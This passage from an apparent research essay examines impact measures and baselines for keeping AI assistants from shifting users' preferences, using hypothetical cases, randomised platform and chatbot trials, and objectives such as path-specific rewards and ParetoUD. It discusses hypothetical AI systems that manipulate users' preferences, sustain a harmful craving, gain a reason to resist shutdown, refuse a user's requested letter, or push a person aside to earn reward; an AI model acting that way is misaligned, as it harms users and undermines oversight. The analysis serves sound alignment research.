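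Joe's AI could also fail to undo a side effect of its own advice. To help him through the first month of quitting, it advises him to avoid his friends at the pub, who all smoke. By the time he has stopped smoking, staying at home has become a habit, and the stepwise baseline gives the AI no reason to suggest that he call them. Comparing Joe's life with how it would have gone if the AI had done nothing from the start would give it a reason to suggest this, but also a reason to get him smoking again.

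Lindner and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of offsetting. A system should undo the effects of the means it used, such as the open door, but not the results it was supposed to achieve. They suggest using a causal diagram to identify the effects of completing the task, then protecting those effects from reversal. This might work for Joe, who asked for help with one particular craving. It is less clear which effects the method would protect for Mara, who asked about rotas, money and her mother, and never asked the assistant to change her career or keep it the same.

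Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the beginning. To prevent bad offsetting, they suggested that designers keep rewarding the system for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no finished state, that a large continuing reward could outweigh later harms, and that continuing the reward would give the system a reason to avoid being switched off. An AI that earned points for every week Joe didn't smoke would have a reason to stop him deleting the app. The question remains open, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it penalizes each effect only once and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

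A stepwise baseline can also miss a large effect that builds up in small steps. Suppose a tobacco company's chatbot keeps Joe's craving at 8 for eight weeks. In any one of those weeks, his craving would have dropped to 7 without the chatbot, so the stepwise distance is never more than 1, and a limit of 1 point a week would never stop the chatbot. But without the chatbot for all eight weeks, his craving would have dropped to 0, so the distance from inaction is 8. The distance from the starting state is 0 because his craving hasn't changed.

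A limit on the running total would catch this, which is a reason to cap both the total and each step, as Kanwal and Tran do. But the weekly figures add up to the distance from inaction only because Joe's craving, in this example, falls by the same amount from any level. If heavier cravings faded more slowly, the sum could differ from that distance.

Oberman (2026) proves a related result about reliance on an AI adviser in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. Checking that each message has limited influence does not usefully limit what a person loses over a long relationship, because the adviser's messages can increase how much of its advice the person follows. Oberman models reliance and leaves changes in what people want for later work. Oberman also notes that people's unaided abilities fade with disuse, so someone may be able to do less alone in December than in January.

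### When doing nothing does harm

Both inaction baselines can fail when somebody already depends on the system. If an AI is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) noted that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline gives the AI no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash that spilled the coffee anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, describe the opposite danger, in which the AI concludes that it would be least disruptive to stop steering.

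Suppose a widower has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year. If it fell silent tonight, he would be desperate to hear from it by tomorrow. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that point, so a message designed to make him just as desperate would count as having no effect on what he wants. This baseline also wouldn't penalise the chatbot for falling silent, since it never penalises doing nothing. Inaction from the start is a safer baseline here, because he managed without the chatbot a year ago. But if the chatbot replaced weekly visits from a counsellor, even that baseline leaves him without support. The same problem arises when an AI takes over a moving car, since doing nothing from the start could cause a crash.

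Lindner and colleagues think a baseline needs to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the system isn't responsible for outcomes it doesn't cause. The default is suitable for measurement, but a limit on the chatbot needs a baseline that would be acceptable for the widower, such as a gradual handover to a human counsellor.

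Neither view supports using such a baseline to choose the preferences an AI should serve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that researchers who study side effects use baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, and don't treat them as a standard of performance.

### When everything changes everything

Another difficulty is that even a small action changes the future in countless ways. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly as a result, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't think it should count as high impact, since almost anything could have swung an election that close. They propose asking what someone could have predicted beforehand, and comparing the probabilities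 of broad outcomes with and without the AI.

A system that compares single outcomes will rate every possible action as disruptive. Lindner and colleagues point out that it may then do nothing at all. Lowering the penalty weight λ enough to let it act may also let it do real damage, because the penalty doesn't separate damage from ordinary chaos. Better prediction makes this worse, since a system that foresees more of its effects is penalized for more of them.

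Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife with this problem in mind. It is a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An AI has to create some patterns and remove others, while fragile patterns nearby and cells that spawn at random make the results hard to predict. To measure side effects, the researchers let the grid run for another 1,000 steps after the AI has finished, and do the same with a copy in which it never acted. They then compare how often each type of cell appears in each place. They measure the difference as roughly the amount of "moving" needed to turn one average pattern into the other.

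When the grid contains random elements, even two runs without any AI differ under this measure by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. Mara's preferences could also differ between two copies of her year without the assistant, if in one of them she missed a bus and sat next to someone who had just sold a company. Researchers therefore need to know how much people's preferences vary without an assistant before they attribute a difference to one.

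Comparing distributions can also hide which outcomes the AI caused. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the AI to leave the person alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the others. An AI that only had to match the 10 per cent could stop the person from breaking the vase and then break it at random one time in ten. The comparison can likewise miss an assistant that changes nurses' minds in both directions. To rule this out, the researchers would compare each run with the same run without the AI, keeping every chance event the same, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

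### From grids to language models

Most of these experiments took place in small grids where the AI could observe everything relevant. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require observing the state of the world. A person's preferences are even harder to observe than the contents of a room.

Some recent work adapts the idea to agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has several overseers score each action against a cautious default, such as deferring to someone else, and adjusts λ in response to observed errors. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects by comparison with a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and the parties can agree on the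 no-op in a contract. Its examples of what to monitor include ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions, but not what users come to want. If Mara and the assistant's maker had agreed on a no-op in advance, they would at least not have had to argue about what "without the assistant" means.

### What a vase doesn't have

The parallel with physical side effects starts to fail with the measure of distance from the baseline. One simple measure is whether the system can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so breaking an egg is penalized as much as setting fire to the kitchen. This wouldn't work for people, because a person can't return to exactly the state they were in before a conversation. The first conversation would incur the full penalty, and nothing the assistant said later could add to it.

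Krakovna and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, they compare how easily the system could reach it from the baseline with how easily it could reach it now, and average the losses:

distance = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability now)

Turner and colleagues' alternative, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the system could pursue a range of other goals if it acted with how well it could pursue them if it did nothing. In one of their tests, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

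Both measures concern what the *system* could still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures attainable utility protects are the agent's own options. This is often good enough for a vase, since a robot that can put the vase back has done little harm by moving it. But an assistant persuasive enough to talk Mara into anything could also talk her out of it. Relative reachability would then give it a low penalty however often it changed her mind, because it could still return her to any earlier state. Attainable utility also penalises gains in the system's abilities, which is an improvement, but it would still miss persuasive power that the assistant already had.

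Unlike a vase, Joe also has an opinion about being changed, and he is glad to crave cigarettes less. As with Bob and Diana, the distance from inaction doesn't reflect this. It would still be 3 points if the AI had raised his craving from 6 to 9 against his will. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI will choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless gas. They conclude that a measure needs some account of which changes are good or bad. Toxicologists can provide that account for a chemical plant, but in Joe's case it has to come at least partly from Joe, whose views the AI may also be changing.

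Beliefs are an intermediate case between objects and preferences. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, extend the idea of side effects from broken objects to unintended changes in what people know or believe. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may leave someone with false beliefs about where the cups are. Anyone can check those beliefs by opening a cupboard, but no similar check can show whether Mara should want a company.

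People also use their preferences to judge every other change. Naiff and Goel argue that a measure of impact has to depend on what humans care about. Otherwise, an AI might count slightly shifting the Earth's orbit over a billion years as a greater impact than killing everyone, because the shift moves more mass. When a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owner usually feels the same about vases as before and can say how bad the damage is. But an assistant that changes what people care about can change how bad they think its effects are. Suppose Mara's assistant reads her private messages, and its designer penalizes it according to how much she minds. The assistant could reduce the penalty by leaving her messages alone or by persuading her that privacy is old-fashioned.

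## Estimating preferences a person never developed

Penalising an assistant for moving people away from a baseline, or just measuring how far it has moved them, requires a numerical estimate of that baseline. Estimating it for Mara's hypothetical year without the assistant is hard for three reasons. She actually lived the year with the assistant. Even then, nobody observed her preferences directly, only what she did and said. And there may be no fact about what she would have wanted without it.

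These problems need different remedies. If researchers could rerun the year without the app, they would see what Mara did, but they would still have to infer her preferences from her behaviour. A perfect mind-reader could report her preferences, but only those of the actual Mara, who used the app. Neither method would be enough if the year came out differently each time they reran it.

### What a trial of a thousand nurses would find

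Researchers can observe only one path per person, so they usually turn to a randomised trial. They could recruit 1,000 nurses, give the assistant to a random half, and ask everyone in December whether they want to start a company. Since only chance decides who gets the assistant, the two halves should be alike on average in their friends, savings and listening habits. If 60 per cent of the nurses with the assistant want a company, against 30 per cent of those without, the assistant raised the share by about 30 percentage points.

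The trial doesn't reveal which nurses changed their minds, because each of them was in only one half. Two very different populations would produce the same result:

| Out of every 100 nurses | If the assistant never puts anyone off | If it changes as many minds as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Want a company either way | 30 | 0 |
| Want one only with the assistant | 30 | 60 |
| Want one only without it | 0 | 30 |
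| Don't want one either way | 40 | 10 |

Mara has the assistant and wants a company. If the assistant never puts anyone off wanting a company, half of the nurses in her position would have wanted one anyway, so there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants one because of the assistant. If it changes as many minds as possible, the chance is 100 per cent. The trial is consistent with both figures and everything between them. Even a trial of a million nurses wouldn't narrow the range, because it would only measure the 60 and the 30 more precisely.

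Even this range applies to Mara only if she is typical of the group. Researchers could restrict the comparison to nurses with a sick mother, small savings and a friend who owns a company, but the more closely the group resembles her, the fewer people are in it. They could also use Mara as her own control by switching the app on and off in alternate months. This method works for a headache pill because the effect wears off. But if the assistant convinces Mara in March, she may still be convinced in April, so her preferences that month can't be treated as those of someone who never used it.

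### From what she does to what she wants

A trial also needs some way of finding out what people want. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues relied on a choice model, an assumed rule that connects what people like with what they pick. In their simulation it had roughly this form:

chance of picking an item ∝ how common the item is in the feed × e^(β × liking)

Here β measures how consistently people pick what they like best. Suppose Mara's podcast app offers equal numbers of business and other episodes, and 70 per cent of the episodes she plays are about business. By this rule, β times the difference in how much she likes the two kinds equals the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. But her listening doesn't determine β and the difference in liking separately. The difference could be 0.85 if β is 1, or only 0.21 if she chooses more consistently and β is 4. If 70 per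 cent of the episodes on offer had been about business, the same listening would show no preference.

Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. They found that a wrong choice model tends to predict people's picks less well, which gives researchers a way to improve it. Researchers can't use that check to tell the two versions of Mara apart, because both versions predict the same picks. They could avoid the problem by predicting only behaviour, but then they would no longer be estimating preferences.

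Asking people directly is also difficult, because a stated choice reflects what they believe about the options as well as what they want. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected. Afterward, those who had originally asked for a human rated AI's emotional support as highly as those who had asked for an AI had rated it at the start. They may have wanted a supportive listener all along and changed their minds only about where to find one. A survey that asked which they would choose next time would record that change in belief as a change in preference.

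### When there may be no answer

Philosophers usually explain statements such as "if Mara had never installed the app, she would still be content on her ward" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a statement is true if she is content in the possible world most like ours in which she never installed the app. David Lewis objected in 1973 that there may be no single most similar world. In some of the most similar worlds, Mara catches her bus in November and stays content. In others, she misses it, gets talking to someone who has just sold a company, and starts to want a company of her own.

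In that case, Lewis would say it is false that Mara would have been content and also false that she wouldn't have been. All we can say is that she might have been. Stalnaker would say that neither statement is definitely true or definitely false. On both views, better data would not settle the matter, because there is nothing further to find out. (The evidence that people construct many preferences only when somebody asks points the same way.)

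This is a smaller problem for measuring influence than for choosing which preferences to serve. The standard definition of influence compares probabilities, and Mara could have had a 30 per cent chance of wanting a company even if there is no fact about whether she would have wanted one. But an assistant that is supposed to do what she would have wanted can't act on that probability alone, so someone other than Mara would have to choose a rule for turning it into a decision.

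### Effects that no experiment can isolate

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed rewarding a system only for effects of its actions that don't pass through a sensitive part of the world, such as a person's preferences. They conceded that experiments alone can't identify these effects when the consequences unfold over more than one step, a result that comes from a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl.

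Suppose the assistant helps Mara save £3,000 by the spring. She uses the money to pay a carer for her mother, and she rates the assistant more highly as a result. The savings also make a company of her own look affordable, which strengthens her wish for one, and she then rates the assistant more highly because it helps her plan. The designer wants to count the first effect but not the second. To measure the first alone, researchers would need Mara to have the £3,000 when she pays the carer but not when she thinks about her future. They can give money to some nurses and not to others, but they can't make the same nurse both have the money and lack it at the same time.

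The same difficulty arises whenever the system changes something that affects the outcome through both a route the designer counts and one the designer excludes. Over a year of conversations, almost everything the assistant changes will affect the outcome in both ways, including Mara's savings, her free time and her knowledge of business.

Farquhar and colleagues note that further assumptions can fill the gap. A programmer who has written a simulated person can compute her wishes with one bank balance and her spending with the other. Outside a simulator, researchers can sometimes put limits on the size of the effect, but their answer will then depend partly on assumptions that no trial can check.

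### Feeds without the algorithm

Group averages are still useful, and social media platforms have provided some of the best comparisons. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users with the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party's posts more than the main left-wing party's. In Canada, it raised the reach of the Conservatives' posts by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent.

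The people in the control group had never had a ranked feed, so the experiment gives an unusually good view of what happens without one. But the researchers measured only exposure, not what either group came to want. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. A voter could scroll past ten extra Conservative posts a day without changing her mind, or she could change it because the posts annoyed her. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed changed in response to the experiment.

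*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) measured people's attitudes after removing the whole platform. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that both groups experienced leaving. Six weeks away reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. The effects on political polarisation were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small ones.

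Allcott, Gentzkow and others got a different result in an earlier Facebook experiment, which they ran before the 2018 midterm elections and published in 2020. Among 2,897 participants, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that removing one platform matters less during a presidential campaign because people hear so much about politics from other sources. They also note that the two experiments asked about different issues. If the campaign explains the difference, whether a platform has an effect can depend on the year.

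The result most relevant to preference change is that people who had stayed away from the platforms for six weeks kept using them less after the payments stopped on election day. From then until the end of December, they spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook than the control group, and 15 per cent less on Instagram. So using Facebook seems to sustain some of the demand for it. The records don't establish whether people wanted it less or had just lost the habit of opening it.

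These figures are averages for people who would leave a platform for $150. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited, only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Control users spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app, and people who left replaced part of that time with about 11 extra minutes on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. The baseline in this trial is therefore a life with less Facebook and more time on other apps.

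### Switching the algorithm on, and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 of them completed the study. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

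Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party stayed the same. For people who switched the algorithm off, the combined measure moved by less than 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. That group was about three times as large, so a small sample is not a good explanation for the missing effect.

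Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Anyone who later switches the algorithm off still follows those activists and keeps seeing their posts. The researchers checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained and found that the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

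The experiment suggests that switching the algorithm off does not undo the effects of switching it on, but this evidence is indirect because nobody went through both changes. The people who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire to control what one sees, could still have affected them. Someone with that trait might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when a ranked one replaces it.

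The experiment shows why the distinction Carroll and colleagues drew between forecasting users' future preferences and "turning back time" matters in practice. Switching the algorithm off for existing users helps forecast what they will think after seven weeks without it, but doesn't show what they would think if it had never been there. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no change in political attitudes. If ranked feeds have lasting effects, the researchers would have found the same result whether or not the algorithm had influenced people in earlier years, so the finding is less reassuring than many readers thought.

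Mara could make the same mistake by deleting the assistant in December and waiting to see whether she still wants a company. If she does, the assistant might have had no influence, or its influence might have lasted. She would still know what it taught her about cash flow and still subscribe to the podcast it recommended in March.

### Trials of chatbots

The chatbot trials are newer and mostly smaller, and in those discussed below, the control groups had contact with AI too. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues described earlier, the control group read AI-written text, and the shift in values had almost vanished one task later. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgement. Their result suggests that a conversation of up to ten minutes can rearrange the active values without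 changing the lasting order.

A chatbot instructed to persuade may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that avoided morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for a more lenient rating if the person's was above 5 and a more severe one if it was below.

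About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for severity, as it did with 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they don't seem to have noticed that one was trying to change their minds.

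Each participant in this study served as their own control, which avoids the problem with switching Mara's app on and off, as long as arguing about one act doesn't affect judgements of another. One weakness is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question twice. The average in the neutral condition started at about 5.6, so it probably combined high and low ratings whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A chatbot that argued for even harsher judgements of some acts people already condemned would have tested this more directly.

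Shi and colleagues ran a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics, assigned others non-personal topics, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. They asked participants before and after the trial whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations involved personal topics.

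Everyone in this trial used ChatGPT daily, so comparing the three groups would miss any effect of using it rather than not using it. The before-and-after figures would include that effect, along with anything else that changed people's views of AI that month. The final survey came just as the 28 days of use ended, so it doesn't show whether the new preference would last through a month without ChatGPT.

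None of these trials closely resembles Mara's year, since none compared daily use of an ordinary assistant with having no chatbot. The evidence makes it plausible that her assistant changed what she wants, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much.

### A control group that lives with AI

A randomised trial also assumes that giving the system to one person doesn't affect anybody else (the stable unit treatment value assumption). When this fails, the system also affects the control group, which then no longer shows what life without the system is like. Huszár and colleagues say that their Twitter experiment does not satisfy this assumption. Users with a chronological feed still saw what their friends shared, and the ranking algorithm had helped choose what those friends saw. They expect this made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effects of ranking.

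Spillover gets worse as a technology spreads. Suppose that having an assistant raises a nurse's wish to start a company by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that living in a society where everyone has one raises it by 20 points, whether or not she has one herself. Suppose also that this second effect grows in proportion to the number of users. When a tenth of the population has an assistant, nurses in the control group are 2 points above where they would be in a world without assistants, and nurses in the treatment group are 12 points above. When nine tenths have one, the figures are 18 and 28.

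A trial would measure a difference of 10 points in both years, missing a sixth of the assistant's effect on its users in the earlier year and almost two thirds in the later one. A regulator who saw both results could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the influence of assistants had not changed.

Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole hospitals instead of individual nurses, which would capture the influence of colleagues on one another but not that of podcasts, advertisements or friends who work elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues warn that their own trial could not capture such society-wide effects either.

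Looking for people who have never used an assistant doesn't solve the problem either. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users. As that number grows, the people who avoid chatbots become more unusual, and they still read, hear and work with what others produce with AI. A nurse who refuses to use an assistant in 2026 probably differs from Mara in other ways that affect whether she wants to run a company.

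### Rebuilding the missing year from earlier data

If nobody now lives in a world without AI, researchers can try to project trends from before AI forward. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues did this for speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They studied YouTube recordings of academic talks from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found that speakers began to use words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often than expected from the earlier trend.

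The study assumes that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, and that nothing else changed the use of those words at the same time. It also can't easily distinguish speakers who have picked up a word from speakers who are reading a script that ChatGPT helped write. For preferences, the main difficulty is the lack of old data. YouTube has years of recorded speech from before ChatGPT, but there is no comparable archive of nurses being asked every month, in the same words, how strongly they want to start companies. People may also change how they talk without changing what they want.

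Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do something similar for one person, using the record of her later behaviour. They first estimate the preferences she started with, then work out how those preferences would have developed under a different system. In Mara's case, the calculation would be:

P(wants a company without the assistant | her record) = Σ P(wants a company without the assistant | January state) × P(January state | her record)

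The sum covers every state she might have been in when she installed the app. Suppose there are only two, restless and settled, and her record suggests a 70 per cent chance that she was restless. If, without an assistant, 40 per cent of restless nurses and 10 per cent of settled ones come to want a company, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 31 per cent.

Carroll and colleagues train one model to infer people's initial preferences from their later choices. The data don't include what people would have chosen under a different recommender, so they train a second model to reproduce people's actual choices given those initial preferences, then run it with a different recommender in place of the real one. They warn that the results may be poor if the new recommender leads people into situations unlike those in the data.

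This is a reasonable approach for a platform that has used many different recommenders and kept records of all of them. Stray and colleagues point out that Twitter's real control group is an exception, and that researchers generally have to simulate the alternative. They add that people behave differently when an algorithm changes, so a simulation has to predict new behaviour as well as replay old behaviour. An assistant's maker is in a worse position because it has detailed logs of people who use its assistant but none of people who don't, so it can't learn from those logs how a restless nurse develops without the assistant.

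Mara's own record is also a poor guide to her state in January, because the assistant took part in every recorded conversation. The estimate would be much more reliable if someone had asked her what she wanted before she first opened the app.

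## How systems behave when trained toward the baseline

Suppose the assistant's maker had asked Mara what she wanted in January, and so had a fair estimate of how her wishes would have developed without the app. An engineer would still have to build that estimate into the assistant's objective, the quantity it is trained to increase. The engineer could do this in several ways, which lead to very different assistants.

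### Scoring by the wishes she would have had

One option is to let the Mara of the other year do the scoring. In their 2024 comparison of eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward:

maximise E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

At each step, the inner sum averages the scores the person would give in each cognitive state she could be in, weighted by the chance that she would be in that state by then under the inaction policy.

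In December Mara asks for help with her resignation letter. Without the assistant, she would have had a 30 per cent chance of wanting a company. Suppose a Mara who wants one would score the finished letter at 30, and a Mara content on her ward would score it at −20. Writing the letter is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−20) = −5 and declining is worth 0, so the assistant declines. It would write the letter only if the chance had been above 40 per cent. How firmly Mara asks makes no difference, because her present preferences don't appear in the formula.

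For the same reason, the assistant gains nothing by changing those preferences. This is the purpose of the design, and it is enough to keep Bob away from the conspiracy videos. But another of the paper's examples shows that a system can change a person without gaining from the change.

In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then find that he hates it. Without the assistant, he would keep dreaming of poetry without writing any, so the baseline always uses the ambitious Derek's preferences to score outcomes. The best policy by that standard is to push the real Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores each further step at −10 once he is a poet.

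By maximising the baseline's own score, this assistant has turned Derek from a man who longed for poetry into one who can't stand it. It has no control incentive, since it would score just as well if he loved the work. His aversion is a side effect of giving the ambitious Derek what he wanted.

Derek has lost his ambition to be a poet, and the objective gives that no weight however long he goes on hating his work. Someone could defend the assistant by pointing out that he had wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and that many people put up with misery for the sake of an ambition, but those people still have the ambition.

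In the clickbait example, users who have only ever seen news would score a piece of clickbait highly. The objective relies on the scores of these users, who have never been let down by clickbait, so the recommender serves clickbait at every step.

### Forbidding any departure

A stricter objective goes back to the scores of the actual person but rules out influence altogether:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

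The part before the comma is the real-time objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The condition after it protects both Bob and Derek by excluding every policy that influences the person, as Carroll and colleagues define influence.

The rule also excludes much ordinary help, because even the smallest shift counts as influence. If sorting out Mara's rota gave her free evenings, and those made her slightly more likely to want a company, the assistant could not sort out her rota. For Bob, Derek and Diana, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. The recommender in the clickbait example can still be somewhat useful, but only because the researchers had defined inaction as serving news. A system's usefulness under this rule depends largely on how much useful work its designers include in their definition of inaction.

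### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits some influence. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that a person with preferences θ would expect to give policy π. The system must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for one self without making things worse for another. This rule is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

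Unlike the real-time objective, this rule never adds one self's points to another's, so it doesn't need the disputed assumption that different selves score on a common scale. It can also allow an AI to change someone. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can talk Taylor into either. The cook would rather be a cook and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but all three selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule allows both kinds of persuasion. It doesn't rank them, so the choice between the two careers depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

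Such agreement is rare in the paper's other examples. Bob's original self loses 110 points each time the system shows a conspiracy video instead of doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that includes even one such video. Derek's unhappy self vetoes poetry, and the tired Diana vetoes the nudges. Kanwal and Tran say the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings too.

The more powerful the system is, the more selves have a veto. Suppose Mara's assistant were persuasive enough to turn her into someone who despises planning ahead. It might never do this, but that version of Mara would still be reachable, so she could veto help with a savings plan. It makes sense for a more powerful system to face tighter limits, but not for those limits to depend on the opinions of selves that no sensible policy would produce.

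A unanimity rule can also permit influence that makes someone's life less pleasant. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and because he always drinks one less than he aims for, he then drinks two. ParetoUD permits this influence, yet Charlie's own daily score drops from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious about water. The researchers admit that the example is implausible, but it exposes a gap in the rule. Each of Charlie's selves judges the two policies by its own preferences, and none judges whether he should become the anxious self. The researchers note that their model cannot directly express a preference about which preferences to have.

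### Ice cream and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tried to remove the system's reason for changing people's preferences at all, without addressing which changes are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by interfering with it deliberately. Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs.

A control incentive over someone's preferences requires a causal route from the system's actions to those preferences and on to its reward. The path-specific objective mentioned earlier cuts that route inside the calculation of the score. The rest of the world responds to the action the system is considering, while the preferences follow the course they would have taken after some default action:

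score of action *a* = expected reward if the system does *a* and preferences develop as they would after the default action

The paper's illustration uses a person's position in place of their preferences. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person beside a river is blocking the short route, and the long route takes so much time that little of the ice cream would be left.

| | Person on the path | Person in the river |
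|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Push the person | Person lands in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. A designer could prevent this by deducting 11 points for pushing, which would bring the total to −1. The path-specific objective needs no deduction. It calculates the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing doesn't clear the short way, and taking it is worth nothing. The agent takes the long way and earns 1. This matters for preferences because a designer can easily write a rule against pushing people into rivers, but would struggle to list every bad way to change what someone wants.

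The researchers also tested an agent that takes a random action one time in ten. Sometimes it accidentally pushes the person into the river. It then takes the short way, because the default is now that the person stays in the river. After the 11-point deduction, it ends up with −1, whereas the long way would have left it with −10. On average, this agent scored 1.43, or 0.9 after deductions.

Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. It is one for ice cream, but it is more troubling for preferences because the method, like the stepwise inaction baseline, restarts the comparison at every decision. If the assistant accidentally talked Mara into wanting a company in May, her new wish would be part of the default in June, and the assistant could earn its reward by fulfilling it.

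### Three ways to fill in the default

Designers need an estimate of the default course to calculate the score. The paper offers three and treats the policy baseline as the most principled and the others as rougher substitutes.

| Method | Assumed course of the preferences | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Whatever would follow if a trusted default policy were in charge | A good simulation of the person and the system together |
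| State baseline | Whatever usually follows from preferences like these | Knowledge of how such preferences tend to change |
| Fixed state | No change | A record of the preferences, and a period in which they would change little |

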